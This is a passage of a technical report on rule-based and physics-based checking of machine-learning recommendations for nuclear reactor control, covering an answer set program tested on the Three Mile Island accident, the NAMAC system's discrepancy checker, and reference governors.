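A program can also have several answer sets. Low pressure might be a false reading, which gives two possible diagnoses:

```
stuck_open(relief_valve) :- not faulty(gauge).
faulty(gauge) :- not stuck_open(relief_valve).
```

The procedure of guessing and checking gives two answer sets for these lines, one with a stuck valve and one with a faulty gauge. A constraint can eliminate one of them. It is a rule with nothing to the left of `:-`, and it rejects any answer set that satisfies its conditions. If a second gauge confirms the first, the programmer can add

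```
gauges_agree.
:- faulty(gauge), gauges_agree.
```

and only the stuck valve remains. This particular constraint would be a mistake if both gauges shared a faulty sensing line.

*Specifying and Reasoning about CPS through the Lens of the NIST CPS Framework* (Nguyen, Bundas and colleagues, 2022) is about computer-controlled physical systems. It distinguishes conclusions that appear in every answer set from those that appear in at least one. In a control room, only conclusions that appear in every answer set would count as findings rather than possibilities. The paper also describes a self-driving car with conflicting requirements. The car needs fast, reliable and encrypted messages, but its only channel is unreliable when encryption is on. No design meets all these requirements, so a program that includes them all as constraints has no answer set.

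The same thing would happen to the valve program if a trusted position sensor showed the valve shut while the two gauges still agreed. Each diagnosis would violate a constraint. This is useful to a discrepancy checker because it means the readings fit no situation the rules allow, so either a reading or a rule is wrong.

### What the nuclear program contains

In *Benchmarking an AI-Guided Reasoning-Based Operator Support System on the Three Mile Island*, Hanna, Son and Dinh (2020) built a seven-part knowledge base for a real accident.

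| Part | Content or example |
|---|---|
| System description | The components and the connections between them |
| Variable ranges | The possible values of each variable, divided into steps |
| Possible actions | Every action the program may recommend |
| Conditions for each action | Start the high-pressure injection pump if pressure is below a set value and the pump is not running |
| Rules for unmeasured states | A steam generator lacks water if a pump in its loop has tripped and the water level is too low or keeps falling |
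| Rules for recognizing actions | A pump has tripped if its flow drops from above zero to zero |
| Steam table | The temperature at which water boils at each pressure |

The program uses the steam table to infer whether the coolant is still liquid, which no instrument in the list measures. It compares the coolant temperature at the reactor inlet with the boiling point at the current pressure.

The conditions for an action state when it is allowed, and the program recommends every action whose conditions hold. It doesn't forecast the results of actions or rank them, whereas NAMAC does both, using its prognosis twin and scoring rule. This makes the program's advice easy to trace, but it can recommend an action even when the information it holds gives good reason to expect failure.

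### The accident at Three Mile Island

The second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was a pressurized water reactor, a type with two separate water loops. Water in the primary loop carries heat from the core, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. In the steam generators, it heats water in the secondary loop, which turns to steam and drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer controls the primary loop's pressure. It has a relief valve that opens when the pressure is too high, and a block valve that can shut off the same line if the relief valve fails.

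On 28 March 1979 the pumps that fed the secondary loop tripped. Auxiliary pumps started, but somebody had left their valves closed by mistake, so no water reached the steam generators. The primary loop heated up and its pressure rose. The relief valve opened, as it should, and a few seconds later the reactor tripped and the pressure fell. The control system then signalled the relief valve to close, but it stayed open and coolant poured out.

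A light in the control room led the operators to believe that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The temperature downstream of the valve could have revealed the leak, but a small leak before the accident had already raised that temperature. Steam formed in the core and pushed up the water level in the pressurizer. The operators worried about overfilling the system, so they cut back the emergency water injection. According to Hanna and colleagues, this led to the overheating and fuel damage. More than two hours passed before anyone closed the block valve.

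### Running the program on the accident

Hanna and colleagues fed the program 16 variables for the first 142 minutes of the accident, in 8,521 one-second steps. Seven were recorded measurements, and the other nine had only two values, such as on or off for a pump. A script passed the values to the free solver Clingo and collected its conclusions after each step.

The program also received a list of eight attempted actions. One entry was

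```
attempted(close, pressurizer_pilot_operated_relief_valve, 11).
```

which records an attempt to close the relief valve at 11 seconds. When the readings showed the effect of an action, the program put that action in a separate list under the word `happened`. Shutting down the primary pumps of loop A appears in both lists, as an attempt at 4,402 seconds and as an event one second later. The closing of the relief valve appears only as an attempt.

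| Time | Recorded event | Program's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | Main feedwater pumps trip and auxiliary pumps start | Both steam generators lack water; open the auxiliary pumps' valves |
| 11 s | Reactor trips; relief valve receives the signal to close | The reactor trip happened |
| 16 s | Pressure keeps falling | The relief valve is stuck open |
| 30 s | No action on the relief line | Close the block valve |
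| 279 s | Operators cut back high-pressure injection | The injection pump tripped (at 278 s) |
| 499–500 s | Operators open the auxiliary pumps' valves | No matching event in the list |
| 2,000 s | Injection still cut back | Start the injection pump; close the block valve |
| 6,000 s | Operators are about to stop the last primary pumps | Open auxiliary valve A; start the injection pump; close the block valve |
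| 8,521 s | Operators close the block valve | Close the block valve |

The inference at 16 seconds came from a rule much like the one in the worked example. Under this rule, the relief valve is stuck if it opened and the pressure then fell below the level at which it should have closed. Another rule calls for closing the block valve whenever the relief valve is stuck, so this advice was due from 16 seconds, though it first appears in the printed output at 30 seconds. The operators closed the block valve almost two hours and twenty-two minutes later.

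Separating attempts from events is the most useful idea in the test, because a checker that assumed each order had succeeded would have made the operators' mistake. The NAMAC studies did not test for ordered actions that fail. The same distinction would apply to the pump fault in EBR-II, where a checker could compare an order to speed up the healthy pump with the pump's measured speed.

However, the program did not detect that the light was misleading, because the light was not among its 16 variables. Hanna and colleagues knew that the light showed only that a signal had been sent to the valve, so they entered the signal as an attempt to close it. An engineer writing the rules in 1979 with the operators' understanding of the light would probably have entered the valve's closing as a fact.

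The program also seems to have treated the orders to open and close the relief valve differently. The list of events that happened includes neither the opening nor the closing. But the rule for a stuck valve requires that the valve opened, so the program apparently accepted the attempt to open it as sufficient. This was harmless here because the valve did open.

The diagnosis depended heavily on pressure. A second rule could have confirmed it from a high temperature in the tank that collects the escaping coolant, but that temperature is not among the 16 variables. With pressure alone, a broken pipe elsewhere in the primary loop would look the same, provided the relief valve had opened earlier. The program would wrongly attribute the leak to the valve, and closing the block valve would not stop it.

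Some later output is less convincing. At 30 seconds the program recommended closing both the relief valve and the block valve, although it had already inferred that the relief valve was stuck. At 6,000 seconds it recommended opening an auxiliary feedwater valve that the operators had opened an hour and a half earlier. One of the rules for that valve applies whenever the auxiliary pump is running and the steam generator lacks water, even if the valve is already open. If water was still short with the valve open, the operators needed a different explanation for the shortage.

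The program reported steam in both primary loops at 1,000 seconds and in one loop from 6,000 seconds, but the printed conclusions for 4,000 seconds do not mention steam. About 400 seconds later, the operators shut down two pumps because a mixture of steam and water was passing through them. The printout is a selection, so the conclusion about steam may only have been left out. Or the rule may have missed the steam because it uses the temperature at the reactor inlet. The coolant is hotter when it leaves the core, and steam can form there while the water at the inlet is still below its boiling point.

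### Speed and memory

The run took 96 minutes on a four-processor machine, an average of 0.68 seconds for each one-second step, which is fast enough to keep up with the accident. But some steps may have taken longer than a second, and a live system would need every answer on time. Hanna and colleagues note that most variables don't need an update every second, so a live version could run less often.

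A full plant would be a much larger problem, because control rooms have hundreds of indicators and the work grows faster than their number. A rule about any two of 100 components has 10,000 possible copies for each time step, or 600,000 for a minute of data at one step per second. Good grounding programs skip copies that can never apply, but in the worst case the solver's running time still grows exponentially with the size of its input.

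Hanna and colleagues kept the search small by making the program discard observations and attempted actions after one minute. The program kept its conclusions about events and unmeasured states, so it still reported the stuck valve long after discarding the signal to close it.

The memory limit is sensible for a fast accident, but it makes slow faults harder to find. A thermometer that drifts by one degree an hour moves by less than 0.02 °C in a minute, which would be lost in the noise or when the program divides each variable into steps. The limit may also have contributed to the outdated advice about the feedwater valve, since the operators' order to open it had long since dropped out of memory. Remembering only the orders for longer would take few extra resources, because there were only eight of them.

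### How far one accident can test the rules

Hanna and colleagues knew how the whole accident unfolded when they built the system, and they chose the variables, actions and conditions relevant to it. The correct diagnosis after 16 seconds is good evidence that this knowledge can be written as rules and that a solver can apply them in time. But because the rules were chosen with hindsight, the result does little to show that rules written before an accident would include the ones that turn out to matter.

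The test also covered only one scenario, in which the relief valve was stuck almost from the start. It included no run in which the valve closed properly after a similar drop in pressure, so it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate. Several rules depend on preset limits, and the choice of limits would affect that rate just as the choice of thresholds does in a coverage check.

The recommendations had no effect on the plant because the data came from recordings. If an operator had closed the block valve at 30 seconds, the pressure would have followed a different course and most of the later readings would not apply. The advice at 2,000 and 6,000 seconds is therefore for a plant whose operators had ignored all the earlier advice. To find out whether the advice would have prevented the damage, the team would have had to connect the program to a simulator that responds to actions.

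The test also did not involve a learned model. It shows that a rule-based component can find a disagreement between an order and the plant's response, which is part of what a discrepancy checker needs. One advantage of rules in that role is that they come from engineering knowledge rather than the network's training data. A gap in the data therefore does not automatically create a gap in the rules, although the rules still use the same sensors as the network.

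### Explaining a conclusion

When a program contradicts a reassuring indicator light, the operator needs a reason to believe the program. *Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics* (2008), an earlier paper on logic programs in general, represents the reason for a conclusion as a graph that links each statement to the statements that support it. For the worked example, the graph would link "the valve is stuck open" to three things the operator can check separately: the valve opened, the pressure is low, and no rule shows that the valve closed.

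Some statements have no such support because the solver guessed them, for example when choosing between a stuck valve and a faulty gauge. The graph marks these as assumptions, which are worth showing to an operator because a second instrument reading would help check them. *Explanations for Answer Set Programming* (2023) describes a method that looks for the smallest sets of assumptions and avoids assuming the conclusion it is meant to explain, unless there is no alternative.

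*Generating explanations for answer set programming applications* (2021) also produces graphs for false statements, so an operator could ask why the program did not conclude that a valve was closed. For the nuclear program itself, *An Application of ASP in Nuclear Engineering* (2020) describes an explanation module that addresses questions such as why an event occurred and what the operators should do, again with Three Mile Island as the example.

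The engineers who maintain the rules need explanations too, especially when a program has no answer set. The survey *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (2026) describes several debugging methods. One finds a minimal group of rules that cannot all hold together, where removing any one would make the program consistent. Another lets the engineer build the expected answer step by step until the process fails. Such tools would be close to essential in a plant with thousands of pages of procedures, where different people would write different rules.

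An explanation shows how a conclusion follows from the rules and readings. If a pressure gauge is wrong, the explanation can be logical and the conclusion still false. The explanation also has to be short enough to read during an emergency. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, observe that researchers have paid much more attention to the accuracy of diagnostic models than to how to present the results to operators.

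### Missing rules

Hanna and colleagues say an advantage of answer set programming is that engineers can formally prove that a program's rules are consistent and that the program behaves correctly. Such a proof covers only the rules that somebody wrote. The researchers acknowledge that it is difficult to verify whether those rules are complete, and conclude that people need to review and test the system.

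Their own list of conditions illustrates the problem, because it includes a condition for starting the high-pressure injection pump but none for turning it off. When the operators cut back injection at 279 seconds, no listed rule could flag the action itself. The program did recommend restarting the pump, which was good advice at 2,000 seconds. But a checker that relied on these conditions to find forbidden actions would have allowed the most damaging order of the accident.

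Negation as failure makes gaps like this hard to notice, because the program treats anything it cannot derive as false. Suppose an alarm rule reads

```
alarm :- pressure(low).
```

and the pressure gauge stops reporting. The program can no longer derive that the pressure is low, so no alarm sounds. The output is the same as when the pressure is normal.

Answer set programming offers a partial remedy. As Lifschitz explains in AI Magazine, a minus sign in front of a statement means that the program has positive evidence that the statement is false, which is stronger than having no evidence that it is true. A more cautious rule would be

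```
alarm :- not -pressure(low).
```

This alarm sounds unless a working gauge shows that the pressure is not low. It would sound whenever a gauge went out of service, so engineers would have to reserve it for the few quantities where a missed alarm is much worse than a false one. It does not address hazards that nobody has written a rule for.

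## Checking a recommendation before it is carried out

A checker can apply rules to a recommendation before anyone acts on it. The project's final report, *Development of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control (NAMAC) System*, describes NAMAC's advice as operating procedures produced in real time. Engineers review ordinary procedures long before a crew needs them, but there are only seconds to review one that a program produces during an accident, so the review has to be automatic.

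Checking a recommendation before it is carried out can prevent harm, but much of the check has to rely on a forecast. Tools such as Idaho National Laboratory's *Explainable discrepancy checker and diagnosis for digital Twin-based supervisory control system* compare predictions with measurements, so they can reveal bad advice only after the plant has begun to respond.

### The 2021 reasoning-based checker

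Hanna, Lin and colleagues (2021) presented their checker in *Trusting Machine Learning in Nuclear Plant Control*, at an online conference on plant instrumentation and control. Of the five authors, Hanna, Son and Dinh had written the project's rules for Three Mile Island, and Lin, Athe and Dinh had worked on its digital twins.

Only second-hand accounts of how the checker works are readily available. The most direct is by a group that includes three of the same people. In *Trustworthiness of Digital-Twin-based Automation Technology in Nuclear Power Plant Operation*, Athe, Cittadino and colleagues (2025) say the checker was purely rule-based, knew only selected rules about the twins' constraints and bounds, and could explain little. They don't list the rules or give any test results, so readers can't tell from their account how many errors the checker caught or how often it raised a false alarm.

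The 2020 design by Lin and colleagues includes two discrepancy checks. The first takes place between development and operation, when a digital twin must show acceptable accuracy and coverage before it enters service. The second runs during operation and compares the twins' outputs with the observed plant state. Lin explains in the project slides that a neural network learns correlations, which may not reflect causes, so the team also wanted a rule-based component that can reason and hold human knowledge.

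Rules about bounds are easy to write and also easy to get wrong. Here is an illustrative set in the language of the Three Mile Island program, where 955 newton-metres is 150% of the pump's nominal torque:

```
reject :- proposed_torque(T), T > 955.
reject :- forecast_peak(F), F > 685.
allow  :- not reject.
```

If the prognosis twin fails and no forecast arrives, the second rule can't apply. A proposal with an acceptable torque then passes, even though nobody knows what it will do to the fuel. A safer version requires positive evidence for every condition:

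```
allow :- proposed_torque(T), T <= 955, forecast_peak(F), F <= 685.
```

Bounds on the twins themselves are harder to set. In the database that supplied NAMAC's training data, Lin and colleagues list fuel temperatures from 92% to 107% of the nominal 605.8 °C. The highest is therefore about 648 °C, while the operating limit is 685 °C. Any forecast near the limit is an extrapolation, and these are the forecasts for which a correct check matters most. A rule that discarded forecasts outside the training range would also discard a correct warning that the fuel was about to overheat. In such a case, the checker should refuse the action rather than treat the forecast as missing.

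The 2021 checker's simple bounds also limited what operators could learn from it. They could see why a proposal was rejected, such as excessive torque, but if it passed, they learned only that it had broken no rules. Athe and colleagues want the system to explain why it recommends a particular action in a particular situation, which a list of limits can't do.

### How NAMAC narrows its options

NAMAC's strategy inventory applies some rules before the prognosis twin makes any forecast. It is based on EBR-II's Emergency Procedure 3-2, which requires restoring normal flow or shutting down. To restore flow, the inventory lists only ways to speed up the healthy pump. If none of them is adequate, NAMAC recommends a scram.

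NAMAC needs no rules about forbidden actions because it can only recommend actions on a fixed list. The list avoids the gap in the Three Mile Island program, which had no rule against cutting back injection, but it also leaves out actions that might help. For instance, it doesn't include a modest cut in reactor power, which would reduce the heat in the fuel.

The inventory then removes options that don't fit the current state. In the 2021 demonstration, Lin and colleagues gave each of the 300 options a reference temperature. The inventory compared these temperatures with the fuel temperature from the diagnosis twin and kept 245 options.

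Lin and colleagues don't say why each of the other 55 options failed, but the 2020 version suggests a likely reason. In that version, each option had a trigger temperature at which the healthy pump would start to speed up. If the fuel is already at 620 °C, an option with a trigger of 610 °C is no longer possible. On this reading, the filter removes such options, and the 245 that remain can still include unsafe ones.

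The filter also depends on the machine learning, because the temperature it uses comes from a neural network. If the diagnosed temperature is 10 °C too low, the inventory may keep options that it is too late to use. Lin and colleagues found that errors in the diagnosis strongly affected which actions NAMAC selected.

The 2020 version had a separate test for safety. For each option *i*, it calculated a margin

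*S*ᵢ = 685 °C − (highest forecast fuel temperature)

and accepted only options with a positive margin. It then recommended the one with the largest margin, or a scram if there were none. When the team tried different temperature limits, the set of acceptable options changed but the best option stayed the same. This makes sense, since lowering the limit by 10 °C takes 10 °C off every margin and leaves their order unchanged. The exact limit matters only when the best margin is close to zero, where it decides between continuing and shutting down.

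The 2021 version replaced this test with the scoring rule, in which points for power and torque can offset overheating. A system could easily combine the two by rejecting every option with a negative margin and then scoring the rest.

Lin and colleagues searched a grid of options because their problem was simple enough for it. They considered answer set programming but judged it better suited to problems with complicated logic. A grid spans the whole range of actions but can miss a good option between two grid points. They found that the spacing strongly affected how well the search covered the available actions. With a coarse grid, NAMAC might recommend a scram when a safe pump setting existed.

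Physical knowledge can also correct a forecast's inputs. In an early version, the inventory's projection of the failing pump's torque could jump away from the last measured value, which a real pump's torque can't do. According to Lin, making the projection continue smoothly from that value cut its typical error from 19.53 to 5.90 newton-metres.

### Adjusting a command to fit the limits

A filter can only accept or reject a proposed change, even when a slightly smaller or slower one would be safe. A reference governor makes the change smaller or slower as needed. It sits between whoever requests a new target and the ordinary controllers that carry it out, and passes on as much of the request as the limits allow.

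If *r* is the requested target and *v* is the target now in force, the governor sets

*v*(new) = *v* + *κ*(*r* − *v*)

where *κ* is between 0 and 1. At each time step it uses a model of the plant to predict what would happen if the new target stayed in force from then on. It chooses the largest *κ* for which the predicted response stays within every limit.

Take an invented reactor whose fuel is at 640 °C, with a limit of 685 °C. Each extra megawatt of power eventually raises the fuel temperature by 5 °C, but the temperature overshoots before it settles. A linear model describes this in steps of ten seconds:

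*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ − 0.5*x*ₖ₋₁ + 2.5*p*ₖ

Here *x* is the temperature rise above 640 °C and *p* is the increase in power, in megawatts. A learned recommender recommends increasing power by 8 MW. The final temperature of 640 + 8 × 5 = 680 °C looks safe, but the model predicts that *x* would be 20, 40, 50 and 50 °C over the first four steps, so the fuel would reach 690 °C before settling.

1. The governor works out how much of the request fits. The full request produces a peak rise of 50 °C and only 45 °C is available, so *κ* = 45/50 = 0.9. The governor allows 7.2 MW.
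2. After ten seconds the fuel is at 658 °C, which seems to leave plenty of room. But the model predicts that the change already under way will carry it to exactly 685 °C. Any further increase would break the limit, so *κ* = 0. The same holds at 20 and 30 seconds.
3. At 40 seconds the temperature is about to fall. The model now shows that the remaining 0.8 MW will fit, and the governor sets *κ* = 1.

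| Time | Fuel temperature with the full request | Power increase the governor allows | Fuel temperature with the governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 640 °C | 7.2 MW | 640 °C |
| 10 s | 660 °C | 7.2 MW | 658 °C |
| 20 s | 680 °C | 7.2 MW | 676 °C |
| 30 s | 690 °C | 7.2 MW | 685 °C |
| 40 s | 690 °C | 8 MW | 685 °C |
| 50 s | 685 °C | 8 MW | 682.5 °C |
| 60 s | 680 °C | 8 MW | 680 °C |

The recommended change is made in full, but 40 seconds later than requested. A filter would have rejected the original request, and a check on the final temperature alone would have accepted it.

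The governor always has a safe choice in this example, because it can keep the present target (*κ* = 0), which it has already checked. But if a pump fault reduces the coolant flow, the fuel may overheat even if the target stays the same. In that case no value of *κ* is safe, so the system needs a separate way to shut the reactor down.

Trimming a command can also do harm if the governor prioritizes the wrong limit. The healthy pump, for example, wears quickly when its torque is more than 50% above nominal, and at excessive speed vapour bubbles may form in the sodium. Lin and colleagues nevertheless consider overspeeding worthwhile if it prevents a severe accident. A governor that treated the pump's limit as absolute would cut the torque and leave the fuel hotter. Engineers therefore have to specify which limits the governor should give up first.

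### Controllers that learn or plan within limits

Model predictive control takes the limits into account when choosing an action. The controller uses a plant model to plan a series of commands, carries out the first, then plans again with new measurements. Reactor researchers have used this method for some time. Lin and colleagues cite a design by Upadhyaya and colleagues (2007) for a lithium-cooled space reactor and, in their 2021 paper, a controller by G. Wang, J. Wu and colleagues (2017) for core power in a pressurized water reactor.

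Reinforcement learning takes a different approach. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for good results. Over many trials it learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost for breaking limits. The program looks for the policy with the highest average reward whose average cost stays below a ceiling *d*:

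maximize E[*R*] subject to E[*C*] ≤ *d*

A common method maximizes E[*R*] − *λ*(E[*C*] − *d*), where *λ* is a penalty weight. Training raises *λ* when the policy breaks the limits more often than allowed and lowers it when the policy breaks them less often than allowed.

This constraint applies to an average. Suppose *C* is the number of seconds the fuel spends above 685 °C and *d* is 1. A policy that keeps the fuel below that temperature in 99 runs and overheats it for 100 seconds in the hundredth averages exactly 1 second per run, so it satisfies the constraint. Limiting the average may be acceptable for pump wear but not for melting fuel, so a policy trained this way still needs a check on each action.

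One option is to combine learning with fixed rules. Lin and colleagues report that Lee, Arigi and Kim (2020) combined deep reinforcement learning with a rule-based system in a system for raising a plant's power. NAMAC's team also worked on reinforcement learning, but for the 2020 strategy inventory, Lin and colleagues decided they had too little data to ensure trustworthy strategies. They used grid search instead, which was slower but showed them every option.

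### Letting a physics model make the decision

In some recent designs, machine learning suggests actions but does not decide whether they are safe. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a design for reactors, aircraft and spacecraft. Learned models propose and rank actions. A rules engine then checks each important action against hard limits before it can reach the equipment, and a validated physics model makes the final decision. A human can override the system.

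The rules have what Grosvenor and colleagues call a non-compensatory veto, meaning that merit elsewhere cannot make up for a broken limit. NAMAC's 2021 scoring has no such veto.

The general pattern has been traced to the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001. A complicated controller runs the system while a simpler, verified one stands by. A decision module switches to the verified controller when the system nears the edge of its safe range. In a reactor, the obvious fallback is a scram. The switch must happen early enough for the fallback to work, so the edge of the safe range must be set some way inside the temperature limit.

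Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a learned model's confidence can't replace an outside check, because the model can be confident but wrong in conditions it wasn't trained on. In NAMAC's 2020 tests, the system wrongly predicted safe outcomes for some severe pump failures outside its training range.

The same division of work could fit NAMAC without much redesign. The prognosis twin would rank the 245 options, and a physics simulation such as GOTHIC would then test only the top one. If the simulated fuel temperature stayed below 685 °C, the recommendation would go to the operator. If not, the simulation would test the next option. The neural network's forecast errors would then affect only the ranking. They might somewhat reduce power or shorten pump life, but they could not on their own cause an unsafe option to reach the operator.

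Speed is the main difficulty. NAMAC uses a network for forecasts partly because it runs much faster than a full simulation. A two-minute simulation would finish too late if the fuel will overheat in one minute, so the system would also need a deadline after which it recommends a scram.

Evidence for GURU comes mainly from other fields. The researchers, who all work for MSBAI, the company that built it, report that their workflow raised the share of airflow simulations that reached a stable solution from under 1% to 74%, over 100 attempts on unfamiliar aircraft shapes. They measured the rules' separate contribution as 13 points on how well the simulations captured the thin layer of air next to the aircraft's surface. These results are useful, but errors are more serious in a reactor, where a failed command can damage fuel rather than waste computer time. For reactors, Grosvenor and colleagues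 report a test of anomaly detection and describe several parts of the control system as research targets. The argument for keeping the final decision away from a learned model is strong, but it is not yet known whether this particular system would make good decisions in a reactor accident.

### When a permitted action is harmful

A command that passes one of these checks will satisfy the written limits if the plant model and the estimate of the plant's state are both right. In the governor example, suppose the fuel is at 650 °C but the governor receives an estimate of 640 °C. A command predicted to raise the fuel temperature to a peak of 685 °C will raise it to 695 °C. If the estimate is right but the fuel heats up 10% more than the model predicts, the peak will be 689.5 °C.

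A wrong diagnosis can also change which action wins. Suppose one of EBR-II's pumps is failing and the upper-plenum thermometer reads low, so the diagnosis twin infers a fuel temperature 25 °C below the true one. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that this error carries straight through to the forecast peak. NAMAC is considering two options, with invented temperatures and the 2021 scores:

| | Raise healthy pump to 120% torque | Raise healthy pump to 150% torque |
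|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak with the wrong diagnosis | 668 °C | 640 °C |
| Points per second for fuel at that peak | 1 | 1 |
| Points per second for torque | 5 | 1 |
| True peak | 693 °C | 665 °C |

Both options follow the emergency procedure because both restore flow. Both torques are within the pump's range, and both forecast temperatures are below 685 °C. If the options score equally on power and fuel during the rest of the transient, NAMAC chooses the gentler one because it is easier on the pump. The operator accepts it and the fuel reaches 693 °C. With the right diagnosis, that option would have failed the temperature rule and NAMAC would have chosen the stronger one, which keeps the fuel 20 °C below the limit.

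Replacing the prognosis twin with a validated simulation would not help if the simulation started from the same false temperature.

NAMAC's acceptance test might not have ruled out such a diagnosis. Lin and colleagues accepted typical errors of up to 5%, or about 30 °C for fuel temperature, which is larger than the forecast safety margin of 20.9 °C for the best option in their main 2020 demonstration. The largest diagnosis error in that demonstration was 13 °C.

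The usual remedy is to lower the limit by the largest error that engineers expect. A 30 °C allowance would lower it from 685 to 655 °C, which would rule out the harmful option in the table but not the safe one. But in the 2020 demonstration, the best option had a forecast peak of 664.1 °C. The lower limit would have forced a shutdown, although the fuel peaked at 655.5 °C, almost 30 °C below the real limit. An allowance of 13 °C would have avoided that needless shutdown, but it would also have allowed the harmful option, since 668 °C is below the resulting limit of 672 °C.

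A more accurate state estimate would permit a smaller allowance for error, and simple physics can help screen the readings behind the estimate. At full power and full flow, sodium warms by about 99 °C passing through EBR-II's core. If flow falls to 75% and power stays the same, the sodium should eventually warm by about 132 °C and leave at 476 °C. A thermometer reading that settles at 455 °C would be inconsistent with the power and flow readings, and a rule could block the recommendation until someone resolves the conflict. The rule would need some tolerance while conditions are changing, because the sodium takes time to warm up and EBR-II's power falls as the core gets hotter.

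## Comparing the plant's response with the prediction

Once the plant has begun to carry out a recommendation, a checker can compare the forecast with the plant's measured response. If the prognosis twin forecast a fuel temperature of 610 °C and the measured temperature is 680 °C, then the forecast, the measurements or the plant must be at fault. NAMAC's discrepancy checker looks for such differences while the reactor is running.

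### How the checker works

Lin and colleagues describe the procedure in their 2021 paper on the improved digital twins:

1. When NAMAC makes a recommendation, it keeps the prognosis twin's forecast of core power and peak fuel temperature for the chosen action.
2. After the action begins, the checker collects the measured core power and the fuel temperature from the diagnosis twin.
3. At set times, it calculates a discrepancy factor for each of the two quantities.
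4. If a factor is too high, the checker sends a scram command. Otherwise the reactor keeps running until the next check.

The difference between the observed and forecast values at one moment is a residual. The discrepancy factor *ζ* combines the residuals over a period:

*ζ* = *ε* / *x*(0), where *ε* = √[(1/*N*) Σ (*x̂*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)²]

Here *x̂*ᵢ is the forecast value at time step *i*, *x*ᵢ is the observed value, *N* is the number of time steps and *x*(0) is the quantity's initial value. The root mean square error *ε* is in megawatts for power and degrees for temperature. Dividing *ε* by *x*(0) gives the error as a percentage of the initial value.

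The limit is 10% for both quantities. Lin and colleagues chose it for demonstration and do not claim that it suits a real reactor.

The paper also contains two versions of the rule. In the description of the checker, the reactor continues if either factor is below 10%, so a scram requires both to reach 10%. In the demonstration and the conclusion, one factor above 10% is enough. If power is 15% away from its forecast and fuel temperature is 3% away, the first version would let the reactor run and the second would shut it down. The team almost certainly intended the second, since a safety check should not ignore a large error in one quantity because another looks normal.

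The stored forecast applies only if the operator does what NAMAC recommended, when NAMAC recommended it. If the operator hesitates for 30 seconds or picks a different pump setting, the plant will depart from the forecast even if both twins are accurate. A practical checker would have to replace the stored forecast with one for the action the operator took.

### The demonstration run

In the 2021 demonstration, one of EBR-II's simulated pumps began to fail at 10 seconds. At 20 seconds the simulation paused while NAMAC chose among its 245 options. It recommended raising the healthy pump's torque to 716 newton-metres, about 12% above normal, starting at 68 seconds. The prognosis twin forecast that the fuel would peak at 608.7 °C and that power would stay between 99.0% and 101.9% of normal.

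The checker ran at 100 and 200 seconds.

| | Check at 100 s | Check at 200 s |
|---|---|---|
| Error in core power | 0.36 MW | 0.54 MW |
| Discrepancy factor for power | 0.60% | 0.88% |
| Discrepancy factor for fuel temperature | 0.48% | 0.43% |
| Result | Continue | Continue |

The first power factor is 0.36 MW divided by the initial 60 MW, or 0.60%. The same calculation for the second gives 0.90%, presumably because Lin and colleagues rounded the 0.54 MW. For fuel temperature, the factors correspond to errors of about 2.9 °C and 2.6 °C.

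These errors are small, but the event was also mild. The forecast peak was only 2.9 °C above the normal fuel temperature, so the typical error at the first check was as large as the whole predicted rise. A twin that always forecast "no change" would also have passed. Its power forecast would have differed from the real twin's by at most 1.9%, and the real twin's forecast was within 0.9% of the plant's actual power, so the no-change twin's discrepancy factor could not have exceeded 2.8%.

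The first check, at 100 seconds, also came early. In the database that supplied the training data, the healthy pump takes 50 seconds to reach its new torque. If it took that long here, it finished at 118 seconds, so its torque was still changing at the time of the check.

The run therefore shows that the parts work together and that the checker raised no false alarms. The run contained no serious error, so it cannot show whether the checker would catch one.

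### What a 10% limit allows

The checker allows the fuel temperature to differ from the forecast by 10% of its normal 605.8 °C, or 60.6 °C. This is about three quarters of the 79.2 °C margin between normal operation and the 685 °C limit. Whenever the forecast is above 624.4 °C, the fuel can therefore exceed 685 °C without triggering the temperature alarm. In the 2020 test run, the forecast peaked at 664.1 °C, well within this range.

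A checker has to allow somewhat more than the usual error, or it would keep raising false alarms. But 10% is twice even the 5% error the team accepted from the twins before putting them into service.

The temperature limit is loose. In the database that supplied the twins' training data, fuel temperatures stay between 92% and 107% of normal, so a twin that always forecast the normal 605.8 °C would never be wrong by more than 8%. It would pass the temperature check on all 5,000 transients, including those in which a pump lost nearly all its torque.

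Power is a better test because it ranged from 60% to 110% of normal in the same database, so a forecast of "no change" could be wrong by as much as 40% at a given moment. EBR-II's power falls as the core heats up, so fuel that became much hotter than forecast would probably also push power below its forecast. The power comparison probably provides most of the protection in NAMAC's checker. Most of that protection would be lost if a scram required both factors to be above 10%, because the temperature check is weak.

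Part of the problem is that a percentage of a Celsius temperature has little physical meaning, because 0 °C is the freezing point of water and not an absence of temperature in the way that zero megawatts is an absence of power. In kelvin, the same fuel temperature is 879, and 10% of that is 87.9 degrees, which is more than the entire margin. A limit in degrees would avoid this problem, and engineers could base it on the distance from 685 °C.

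### Errors that the average hides

The discrepancy factor averages over time, which reduces the effect of noise but also hides short, severe errors. Consider an invented case in which the fuel follows its forecast of 640 °C exactly for 180 seconds and then runs at 740 °C for 20 seconds. The error over the 200 seconds is

*ε* = √[(180 × 0² + 20 × 100²)/200] = √1,000 = 31.6 °C

Dividing by 605.8 gives 5.2%, so no alarm sounds even though the fuel is 55 °C over its limit. To reach 10% in a 200-second window, the 100 °C error would have to last 73 seconds, or a 20-second error would have to be about 192 °C.

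The effect also depends on when the error occurs. If the averaging starts at the recommendation, the longer the plant has matched the prediction, the more slowly the checker reacts to an error. If a sudden 100 °C error followed 60 seconds of perfect agreement, the average would take another 35 seconds to reach the limit, and after 180 seconds of agreement it would take 104 seconds.

*Trustworthiness modeling and evaluation for a nearly autonomous management and control system* (Wang, Dinh and Lin, 2024) describes a later version of the checker that uses the residual at the moment of the check instead of the average. In the invented case, a check during the last 20 seconds would find a discrepancy of 16.5% and raise the alarm. But if the checks are 100 seconds apart, there is only a one-in-five chance that one will fall within an error lasting 20 seconds. A single reading is also more vulnerable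 to noise than an average. Checking every second and raising the alarm if the residual stays too large for, say, three seconds would reduce both problems.

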